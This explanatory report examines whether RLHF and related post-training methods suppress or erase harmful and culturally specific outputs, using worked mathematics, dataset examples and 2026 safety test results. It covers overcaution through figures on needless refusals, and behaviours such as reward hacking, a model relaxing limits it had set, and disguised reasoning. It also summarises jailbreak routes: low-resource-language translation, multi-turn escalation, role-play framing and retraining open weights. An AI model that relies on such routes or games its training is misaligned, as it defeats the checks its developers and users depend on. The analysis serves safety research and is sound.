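# Post-training for human preferences and local law: whether RLHF can remove harmful or culturally specific outputs from language models

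## How a language model is made and what "removing" an output can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train a network on more text than anyone could read. They then train it further, on far less material, to answer questions helpfully and avoid saying certain things. This second step is called post-training. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Companies use post-training to keep models from explaining how to make weapons and to fit them to the laws and customs of the countries where they operate. How well this works depends partly on what "removing" an output means, because a model can stop giving an answer in ordinary conversations while everything needed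 to produce it stays in the network.

### From corpus to chatbot

Apertus is a Swiss model whose developers published nearly everything about it, including the data scripts and intermediate versions, so outsiders can trace how it was made. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of web text in 1,811 languages. Before training, the team dropped pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It also scored documents in nine languages for toxicity, using classifiers (small models that sort text into categories), and deleted the highest-scoring 5% in each language. This removed the same share from each of the nine languages regardless of how much abuse its web pages contained, and left some 1,800 other languages unfiltered for toxicity. The categories were four kinds of prejudice plus violence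 and abuse, so the filter did not target weapons chemistry or disputed history.

Next came pretraining, which adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gets a little better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training left out prediction errors on a small share of those tokens to keep the model from memorizing passages.

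Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or five more questions in the style of an exam paper. It has had little or no training on how to treat a request, and none on when to decline one. Pretraining and post-training are not completely separate. The Apertus team mixed example instructions into the last part of pretraining, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice for a fully open American model.

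Post-training of Apertus began with supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers, about 4.2 million of them. In the next stage, preference training, the team collected several answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained the model towards the better ones. For 380,537 prompts on uncontroversial matters, the scores came from a reward model, which another group had trained on comparisons of answers. For 72,698 prompts where a good answer depends on one's politics or morals, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, based on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. It relied on a Chinese language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to rate how well each answer adhered to the charter. Qwen3-32B also decided which prompts counted as controversial, and its sorting matched human labels 73% of the time.

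After post-training the parameters stay fixed, but two layers can be added around them. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. LM Studio's *apertus 2509*, a page for people who run the model on their own computers, gives one that begins "You are Apertus, created in Switzerland". The version the developers recommend also contains a summary of the charter. The second layer is a filter, separate software that checks the user's request or the finished answer and blocks what it recognizes. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the model's download page, announces a filter for people who want their personal data deleted and advises users to download a new copy of the filter every six months, but does not yet offer it.

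| Stage | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and pretraining | The developer | A new run; about 6 million processor-hours for the larger Apertus, by the estimate of Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Post-training | The developer, and anyone who can download the parameters | Days; about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for Olmo 3 |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the service | Editing a page of text |
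| Filter | Whoever runs the service | Writing or training separate software |

Ettinger and colleagues put the whole Olmo 3 run at $2.75 million in rented processor time, and their nine days of post-training included repeated attempts with different settings. Within post-training, the feedback step can cost much more than the imitation step. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives figures for an early RLHF system from OpenAI: 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the reinforcement learning, not counting the pay of the people who compared answers. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand million million operations per second.)

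At these prices, developers seldom change the corpus and retrain from scratch. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). According to the model's download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they continued pretraining the earlier model on new material and then applied an improved post-training recipe. The new version therefore started from whatever the 2025 run had learned, good or bad.

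Most developers put safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. A user who never sees an unwanted answer is unaffected by which safeguard stopped it, but the difference matters a great deal when someone downloads the model's parameters and runs them without the deployment and monitoring safeguards.

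### Three kinds of unwanted output

Some outputs, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, are dangerous everywhere, and no government wants a chatbot to provide them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cites American, European and company policies that share a concern that models will make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

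Other outputs are illegal in some countries and legal in others. An article in the legal periodical *JUSTICE* explains that section 130(3) of Germany's criminal code covers denial or trivialization of the Holocaust. In the United States, such statements are protected speech. Thailand imposes three to fifteen years in prison on anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, queen, heir or regent, according to JURIST's *UN experts condemn Thailand for using lèse-majesté laws against pro-democracy activists* (2025).

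Thai courts read the lèse-majesté law broadly. In December 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a 46-year sentence for Mongkhon Thirakot, who had shared 23 Facebook posts, according to FIDH (2026), an international federation of human rights groups. The posts included clips from an American comedy programme and a BBC documentary about the monarchy. In February 2026 the activist Pimsiri Petchnamrob received a 32-month sentence over a speech at a rally, according to Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Thailand* (2026). JURIST reports that she had cited a UN rapporteur's criticism of the law in her speech. A chatbot that summarized the documentary or the UN statement for a user in Bangkok would produce text close to what these people were sentenced for, though readers elsewhere would see an ordinary factual answer.

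A culturally specific output is a lawful one that assumes one country's customs, or one government's account of the past, when the user has given no reason to. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, studied customs by having four models rate how acceptable 15 everyday behaviours are in ten settings each. They compared the ratings with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. When the prompt named no country, three models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, which came second for the fourth model. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so they reflect the models' slightly inaccurate version of American norms. Naming a country helped only in part, because the models still put the differences between societies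 at less than half their measured size.

Deleting the American answer would not solve this problem, because the answer may be roughly right for an American user. A developer wants a model that gives it to some people and not to others. Much the same is true of speech that is illegal in only one country, but the nerve agent recipe should be withheld everywhere.

### Three senses of "removed"

An output is *rare in ordinary use* if people who use the model as its developer expects seldom see it. To measure this, a tester gives the model a representative set of everyday requests and counts the answers that contain the unwanted material. "Seldom" must be defined as a specific rate, and that rate depends on how many answers the service gives. If one answer in a million is bad, a service that gives a billion answers a day still gives a thousand bad ones.

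An output is *robustly rare* if the count stays low when the wording, language or setting changes. To check this, the tester asks in Thai instead of English, presents the request as a scene in a novel, swaps the system prompt, or spreads the question over several turns. A model can pass the ordinary count and still fail this test, because no set of post-training examples contains every phrasing. Changing only the language can change an answer. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study in local languages, the models' shortfall in cultural variation shrank by 22% to 69%.

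An output is *absent* if the model lacks the knowledge or tendency that would produce it. Counting how often the output appears cannot establish this, because a model may have the knowledge or tendency and still not produce the output. The tester has to look for traces of it in the network's internal states, or retrain the model briefly and see whether the output returns faster than it would in a model that had never learned it.

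The technical literature uses two words for these distinctions, suppression and erasure. Suppression makes an output rarer but leaves whatever produces it in the model, while erasure means that this source is gone too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that suppression can act on the input, the internal states or the output, and that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. A filter or a system prompt can only suppress, since neither changes the parameters. Post-training does change them, so it could in principle erase, but experiments are needed to show whether it ever does. Bogen and colleagues classify RLHF as a suppression method.

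*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a formal reason why clean outputs are weak evidence that a model has lost information. It divides a network into a backbone, which builds an internal representation of the text, and a decoder, which turns that representation into words. It then derives two bounds on how much information about a sensitive concept remains. The amount visible in the output has an upper bound, which can become very small if the decoder grows insensitive to the concept. The amount in the internal representation has a lower bound, which depends only on the backbone and stays above zero whatever happens to the decoder. Training that mainly adjusts the decoder can therefore keep a concept out of the output while information about it remains in the internal representation.

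Researchers disagree about how strict a test of erasure should be. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, but allows that light retraining may restore some of it. This is roughly robust rarity. The standard is sensible for a model behind a website, where users can only type, but too weak for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also ties the standard to the adversary's access. Behavioural suppression holds, under standard conditions, against people who can only send prompts. True forgetting would also have to hold against people who have the parameters, and the survey calls this an open challenge.

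*Position* (2026) proposes a still stricter definition, in which someone specifies the documents to forget and success means matching a model retrained from scratch without them. A company's rule about what its model should not say falls outside this definition because it rests on a subjective choice and specifies no documents. The definition is clear but hard to apply to most of the outputs discussed here. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out that even someone who wants a song or a book removed rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a vast corpus support it. When they used search tools to assemble the list, the results varied widely between models and methods, and the suppression was not selective.

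Retraining without the offending documents can also fail to remove an output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It still draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs, some of them probably taken at Disney parks. Holocaust denial is a harder case, because a model that has learned the history and how people argue in bad faith could presumably compose a denial without having seen one. The absence of an opinion from a model is therefore much harder to define than the absence of a book's text.

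### What the law needs and what misuse needs

Most speech laws concern what reaches the public. Section 130 protects public peace, and *JUSTICE* reports that German legal scholars reject the reading that it protects historical truth. For certain cases with a foreign element, the *German Criminal Code* makes liability depend on whether the content is disseminated or made available to the public in Germany. None of this requires removing information about Holocaust deniers' claims from a model, and a teacher who wants help rebutting those claims needs a model that has that information.

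European data protection law has already accepted suppression in a similar case. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on requests to Google to hide search results about a person. As Bogen and colleagues recount, Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries and take measures that would at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching them. It did not have to delete the underlying data or act worldwide. The equivalent for a language model would be making an output rare in ordinary use within a territory, with some effort to prevent easy evasion. Bogen and colleagues expect courts to judge developers similarly, by whether they took reasonable steps. Suppression may not be enough, however, to comply with laws about the training data itself.

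Even a modest legal requirement can be hard to meet, as Thailand's lèse-majesté law shows. Anyone can file a complaint, and according to FIDH, private complainants initiated 82 of 135 cases between March 2022 and March 2026. The law makes no exception for good-faith criticism and, as JURIST notes, does not clearly define an insult. A screenshot of a single answer could be enough for a complaint, so a developer who wants to avoid legal risk there has reason to block far more than the statute explicitly prohibits.

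Misuse for weapons requires a different standard, because someone who wants a nerve agent will rephrase, translate and try again, and needs to succeed only once. Making an output rare in ordinary use does not protect against that person. Making it rare even under deliberate attempts protects only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Bogen and colleagues observe that open-weight models cannot enforce system-level guardrails on their own. Whoever runs the model has to add them, and a person planning an attack will not. The dangerous knowledge therefore has to be removed from such a model's parameters thoroughly enough that a short retraining does not bring it back.

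Even removing pages from the training data has limits. Information about toxic molecules follows from the chemistry that schools teach, so a developer who removed everything that leads to it would remove much of the subject. A user can also paste the missing pages into the conversation, and the model can then reason about them much as if it had been trained on them.

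## How preference training changes what a model says

The standard early example of preference training is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Developers have since replaced parts of the method, but its mathematics still shows what preference training can do to an unwanted answer.

### From comparisons to a score

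OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to many of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first stage. Supervised fine-tuning then made the tokens in those examples more probable. This stage contains no examples of what to avoid, so an unwanted answer becomes rarer only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, and raising some lowers the rest.

Comparisons supply the missing information. Contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 further prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a modest number of prompts yields many comparisons. Ranking is also easier than writing an ideal answer or scoring answers out of ten consistently.

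The reward model turns these rankings into scores. It is a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of a next token. Its training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the contractors made. It does this by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

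The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. As a result, no score can mark an answer as forbidden. An answer can only be worse than another by some amount, which reflects how consistently people choose between them and is a poor measure of how much is at stake. If 98% of comparisons favour a polite reply over a rude one, and 98% favour a refusal over a nerve agent recipe, the gap is about 4 in both cases. The formula also fits one set of scores to all raters, even where they disagree.

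### The objective and its optimum

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes an answer to a new prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable, in small steps.

Without some restraint, the model would drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept climbing, but the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell.

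The usual restraint is the KL penalty. Write p₀(y) for the probability of answer y before this stage and p(y) for its probability during training. For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

Both sums run over every possible answer. The first is the average score, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as p departs from p₀. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

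A short calculation finds the best p. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can go inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of q, the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ q)

The term β log Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when p equals q. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

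Suppose a model gives an unwanted answer to 5% of requests of a certain kind and an acceptable one otherwise, and that the unwanted answer scores 4 points lower. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the unwanted answer by exp(−4), or about 0.018, so its share falls from 5% to about 0.096%. Ten million such requests would still produce about 9,600 unwanted answers. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the gap in scores, and would reduce that number to about 180.

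| β | Share of unwanted answers | Cases in ten million requests | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71% | about 71,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.096% | about 9,600 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.0018% | about 180 | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.0000006% | fewer than one | 0.0006% |

The last column is for a person who sends the same request a thousand times. At β = 1, most users would never see the unwanted answer, but this person would probably get it.

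If the reward is finite and β is positive, an answer's share never reaches zero, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential leaves it positive. The network's output layer also gives every token a probability above zero. Many services cut off the least probable tokens when they generate text, which can reduce an answer's frequency to exactly zero for a particular prompt. But the cut-off is a setting in the software around the model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch it off.

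A small β magnifies the reward model's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. If the reward model overrates a flattering falsehood by 1 point, then at β = 0.25 that error multiplies the odds of the falsehood by exp(4), or about 55. Gao and colleagues measured this problem, and it is why developers do not turn the penalty off.

The formula applies to each prompt separately and depends on the reward model's scores for that prompt. If someone asks in a language or style in which the reward model scores both answers alike, the multiplier is one and the unwanted answer stays at 5%. Real training also falls short of the optimum, because PPO learns only from answers that the model writes during training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 256,000 of them. An answer with a probability of one in ten million would most likely never have come up, so training could lower its probability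 only indirectly, through its similarity to answers that did.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes the objective in terms of harm. Training minimizes the KL divergence plus λ times the expected harm, where each answer's harm is scored from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much harm matters. This is the same problem with λ in place of 1/β. The optimum multiplies the odds of a completely harmful answer, relative to a harmless one, by exp(−λ), which is the largest reduction possible because harm cannot exceed 1. Setting λ = 4 gives the β = 1 row of the table. Young treats RLHF and its main successors as one family, and proves that their training pressure falls on the part of an answer where its harmfulness is still undecided, often the opening tokens.

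### Preference training without a reward model

RLHF requires a separate reward model, and a language model that keeps writing new answers while it learns. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can do without both. Their method, DPO, reads the formula for the optimum backwards. If q is the best model for some reward, then the reward must be

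r(y) = β log[q(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. Putting the model being trained in the place of q gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β{log[p(A)/p₀(A)] − log[p(B)/p₀(B)]}))

The developer adjusts the language model until this formula predicts the recorded choices. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the ratio between them grows fourfold, and the formula gives an 80% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The language model thus serves as its own reward model, and the developer can use ordinary training on a fixed list of pairs.

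DPO trains on a fixed list of comparisons, and most datasets contain only one judgement for each pair, so the chosen answer has won every time. Matching a 100% win rate requires an infinite gap in rewards. As Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), DPO can then keep pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty stops restraining it. This suppresses the particular text in the dataset, but the model may still express the same content in countless other wordings.

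The formula also doesn't account for where the lost probability goes. If the chosen answer falls to half its starting probability and the rejected one to an eighth, the ratio has again grown fourfold and the DPO loss falls by the same amount. The lost probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the pairs consisted of two similar refusals, and training on them shifted probability from refusals in general to harmful answers. The result shows a risk of DPO but doesn't prove that the method fails, because selecting pairs carefully reduces the problem.

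DPO can thoroughly change a model's manner. Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 over several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best among several sampled answers, and DPO. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the 8-billion-parameter base model and its post-trained version the same 84 unfinished sentences, most of them on politics, history or science. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people, while the post-trained model described the proposal neutrally. Both gave similar practical advice when asked to complete a sentence about the best way to cook a steak. Llama 3.1's post-training used no reinforcement learning, so the even-handed tone came only from example answers and preferred answers.

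Developers have since returned to reinforcement learning in other forms. As Tam recounts, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each answer with a group of others sampled for the same prompt, so it doesn't need one of PPO's auxiliary networks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human ratings with results that a program can check, such as whether computer code passes its tests. Developers use it to train current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They often combine the methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then training on verifiable rewards. No program can check whether an answer is respectful or lawful, so developers still need someone's judgement for those qualities.

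### Written principles and policies

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human raters of harmfulness with a model that applied a short list of written principles. They started from a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model answered, criticized its own answer against a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrote it. After several rounds, they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

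Next, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. These choices and human comparisons for helpfulness trained a reward model, which was then used for RLHF as before. The Apertus team's method, which uses a Chinese model to score answers against a Swiss charter, derives from this one.

Constitutional AI changes where the comparisons come from but leaves the optimum as it was. An answer that violates the principles gets a lower score and a smaller multiplier. The main advantage is that the developer has more control. A developer who wants different behaviour can edit a sentence in the principles and generate new comparisons, whereas RLHF would require new instructions for the raters and another round of paid work. The drawback is that the judging model's misreadings of the principles become part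 of the reward. People also remain part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes both post-training towards the values in a written constitution and the use of crowd workers who select preferred answers and try to provoke bad ones.

A model trained this way learns the effects of the rules without being taught the rules themselves. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches them directly. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, gave a reasoning model a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and had it reason about how the policy applied before answering. A second model, which also had the policy, filtered out poor examples. The team then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that it had to learn to recall the rules. Next they used reinforcement learning,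 with the second model scoring the answers. The team hid the reasoning from the scoring model at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks good might teach a model to disguise its reasoning.

Guan and colleagues reported both fewer successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training) and fewer needless refusals. This is plausible because a model that recalls a rule can apply it to a request unlike anything in its examples, whereas one that has only learned which requests resemble refused ones will sometimes refuse a harmless question about computer processes because it contains a word such as "kill". A model that recalls the rule still contains the knowledge the rule restricts, and needs some of it to recognize what the rule covers.

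These methods still left the model to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this choice works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. A chemistry teacher and a would-be bomber may both ask why a compound is unstable, and a general explanation helps the teacher without giving the bomber a procedure. Their method multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score. A fully unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores lower than a safe answer that offers something useful. OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is accordingly the share of responses and actions that its policies allow, whether or not they are refusals.

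Training can also make the limits on a model's answers depend on who is asking. OpenAI post-trained Astra to follow stricter rules, on matters such as sexual content and dangerous challenges, when the system knows or predicts that a user is under 18. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmless and dangerous uses when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Other users can still get the more permissive answers, so this kind of training cannot aim to remove those answers from the model.

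### InstructGPT's toxicity results

InstructGPT was the first large test of whether RLHF reduces offensive output. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 by a wide margin, and even a 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, some of which tend to lead models to write abusive continuations.

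InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful continuation. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for a toxic continuation. InstructGPT did not improve significantly over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

The contractors who compared answers for training were told to put helpfulness to the user first, which explains much of this. The reward model therefore gave high scores to answers that followed instructions, including instructions to be abusive, and the factor exp(reward/β) raised the probability of abuse when a user asked for it. The optimization worked as intended, but the reward did not distinguish between good and bad requests. Later systems are also trained on refusals, so the 2022 figures are weak evidence of how often a current model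 causes harm.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and several of its other models. The tests used single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Some requests were clearly harmful, and graders checked whether the response helped with the harm. Others were legitimate requests on the same sensitive subjects, and refusing them counted as an error. Every model was tested without a system prompt, as a programmer would use it, and all except Mythos 5 were also tested with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Filters and live monitoring were off.

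| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Needless refusals, no system prompt | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

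The percentages for harmful answers cover only harmful requests, which are a small part of what people ask, so the rate in everyday use is far lower. The grading was also strict. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request but then add practical detail meant to reduce the danger. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. That answer counted as a failure, though many public health workers would approve of it.

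Adding the system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by a factor of eleven, although the model's parameters were the same with and without it. Post-training had evidently left the model able to decline most of those requests, and a page of instructions was enough to make it do so. A programmer who leaves out the instructions gets the higher rate of harmful answers.

The system prompt also raised the rate of needless refusals from zero to 0.34%. If a model received a million requests on sensitive subjects and one in a thousand was harmful, then at the rates in the table the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. The test requests are not a random sample of real ones, so this ratio is only an illustration. But wherever harmful requests are rare, even a small rise in the refusal rate mostly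 affects people who meant no harm. Whether 70 refusals are too many depends on the harm, since almost anyone would accept them to prevent help with a biological weapon, but many would not to prevent advice on safer injection.

Reducing harmful answers tends to increase refusals of harmless requests, and vice versa, because a model has to infer a user's intention from text. A toxicology student and a poisoner can send exactly the same question, and training can only change how often the model answers both of them. A higher reward for refusing that question makes refusal more probable for the student too. Other requests contain clues to intention, in their wording or in the earlier conversation, and a model that interprets those clues better can reduce both errors.

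Comparisons between Anthropic's models show that a new model can refuse more readily or less readily than others. In tests of malicious computing requests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless requests. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent, the model helped with legitimate security tasks, including ones that attackers might also want done, more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often.

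OpenAI's results suggest that the trade-off can also ease. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer unnecessary refusals and judgemental caveats. The company built its main safety tests from conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers. These tests are useful for tracking improvement from one model to the next, but they do not measure the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use, and their results cannot be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

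Longer conversations are harder for current models than single requests. On single harmful requests about child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly 99.90% of the time. When a simulated user worked towards the harmful goal over several turns, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour appropriate throughout in only 84% of conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, this rose to 100%. Reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise.

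The language of a harmful request used to make a very large difference to whether a model answered it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer from GPT-4 for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. The gap now seems to be small for the languages that Anthropic tests. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of the model's responses were harmless overall, with minimal differences among seven languages. The seven languages in the September tests were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and Anthropic published only the combined rates for those tests.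 All seven have a lot of text online, so these results do not show how the models behave in Zulu or Thai.

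## Whose preferences are collected and how they are combined

### Raters and their instructions

A reward model is trained on the judgements of particular people following set instructions. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI published that information, but Ryan, Held and Yang noted in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) that most teams that have since built preference datasets have not described their raters. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), developers have typically found raters through crowdwork platforms and outsourcing firms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI.

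The instructions given to raters can change which answer they prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe Anthropic's public HH dataset, which has two parts. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one part, and the answer that did not go along with a harmful request in the other. The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite verdicts, but a reward model trained on the whole dataset is not given the instruction that each rater was following.

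Many raters also work under a company's definition of a good answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, observe that these definitions are often narrow. OpenAI's Model Spec is one public set of rules, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Raters can apply their own judgement only where a company's rules leave room for it. If the rules call for neutrality on abortion, a rater who wants the model to take a side must still choose the neutral answer, and the dataset records the company's position as a human preference.

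Companies have reasons to limit raters in this way. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines, and the participants scored refusals lower than other answers. Training on such ratings could make a model refuse less often in general, including when a company needs it to refuse for legal or safety reasons.

The rater can also be a model, as in Constitutional AI. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied most closely had learned from GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. GPT-4 had gone through RLHF, so the choices of OpenAI's raters indirectly influenced these models.

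### A 60–40 split

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the secular reply and 40% the religious one, and that the model starts out equally likely to give either.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The RLHF optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the secular reply by exp(gap/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

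| β | Odds multiplied by | Secular reply | Religious reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 2% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the split among the raters, but at β = 0.1 the religious reply nearly disappears, even though two in five raters preferred it and none judged it harmful. Developers normally set one β for all of training rather than one for each question, so a value low enough to suppress dangerous answers also suppresses harmless answers that a minority prefers.

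According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent systems reduce several raters' judgements of a pair to a single majority label. This discards the minority's votes before training starts. In the example, the secular reply would then appear to win every time, and the model could almost stop giving the religious reply, whatever the value of β, as can happen with rejected answers in DPO.

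The minority may also have far more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the information may not find out how they could afford to study. The comparisons used in training don't record how much the information matters to those students.

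### Three or more answers

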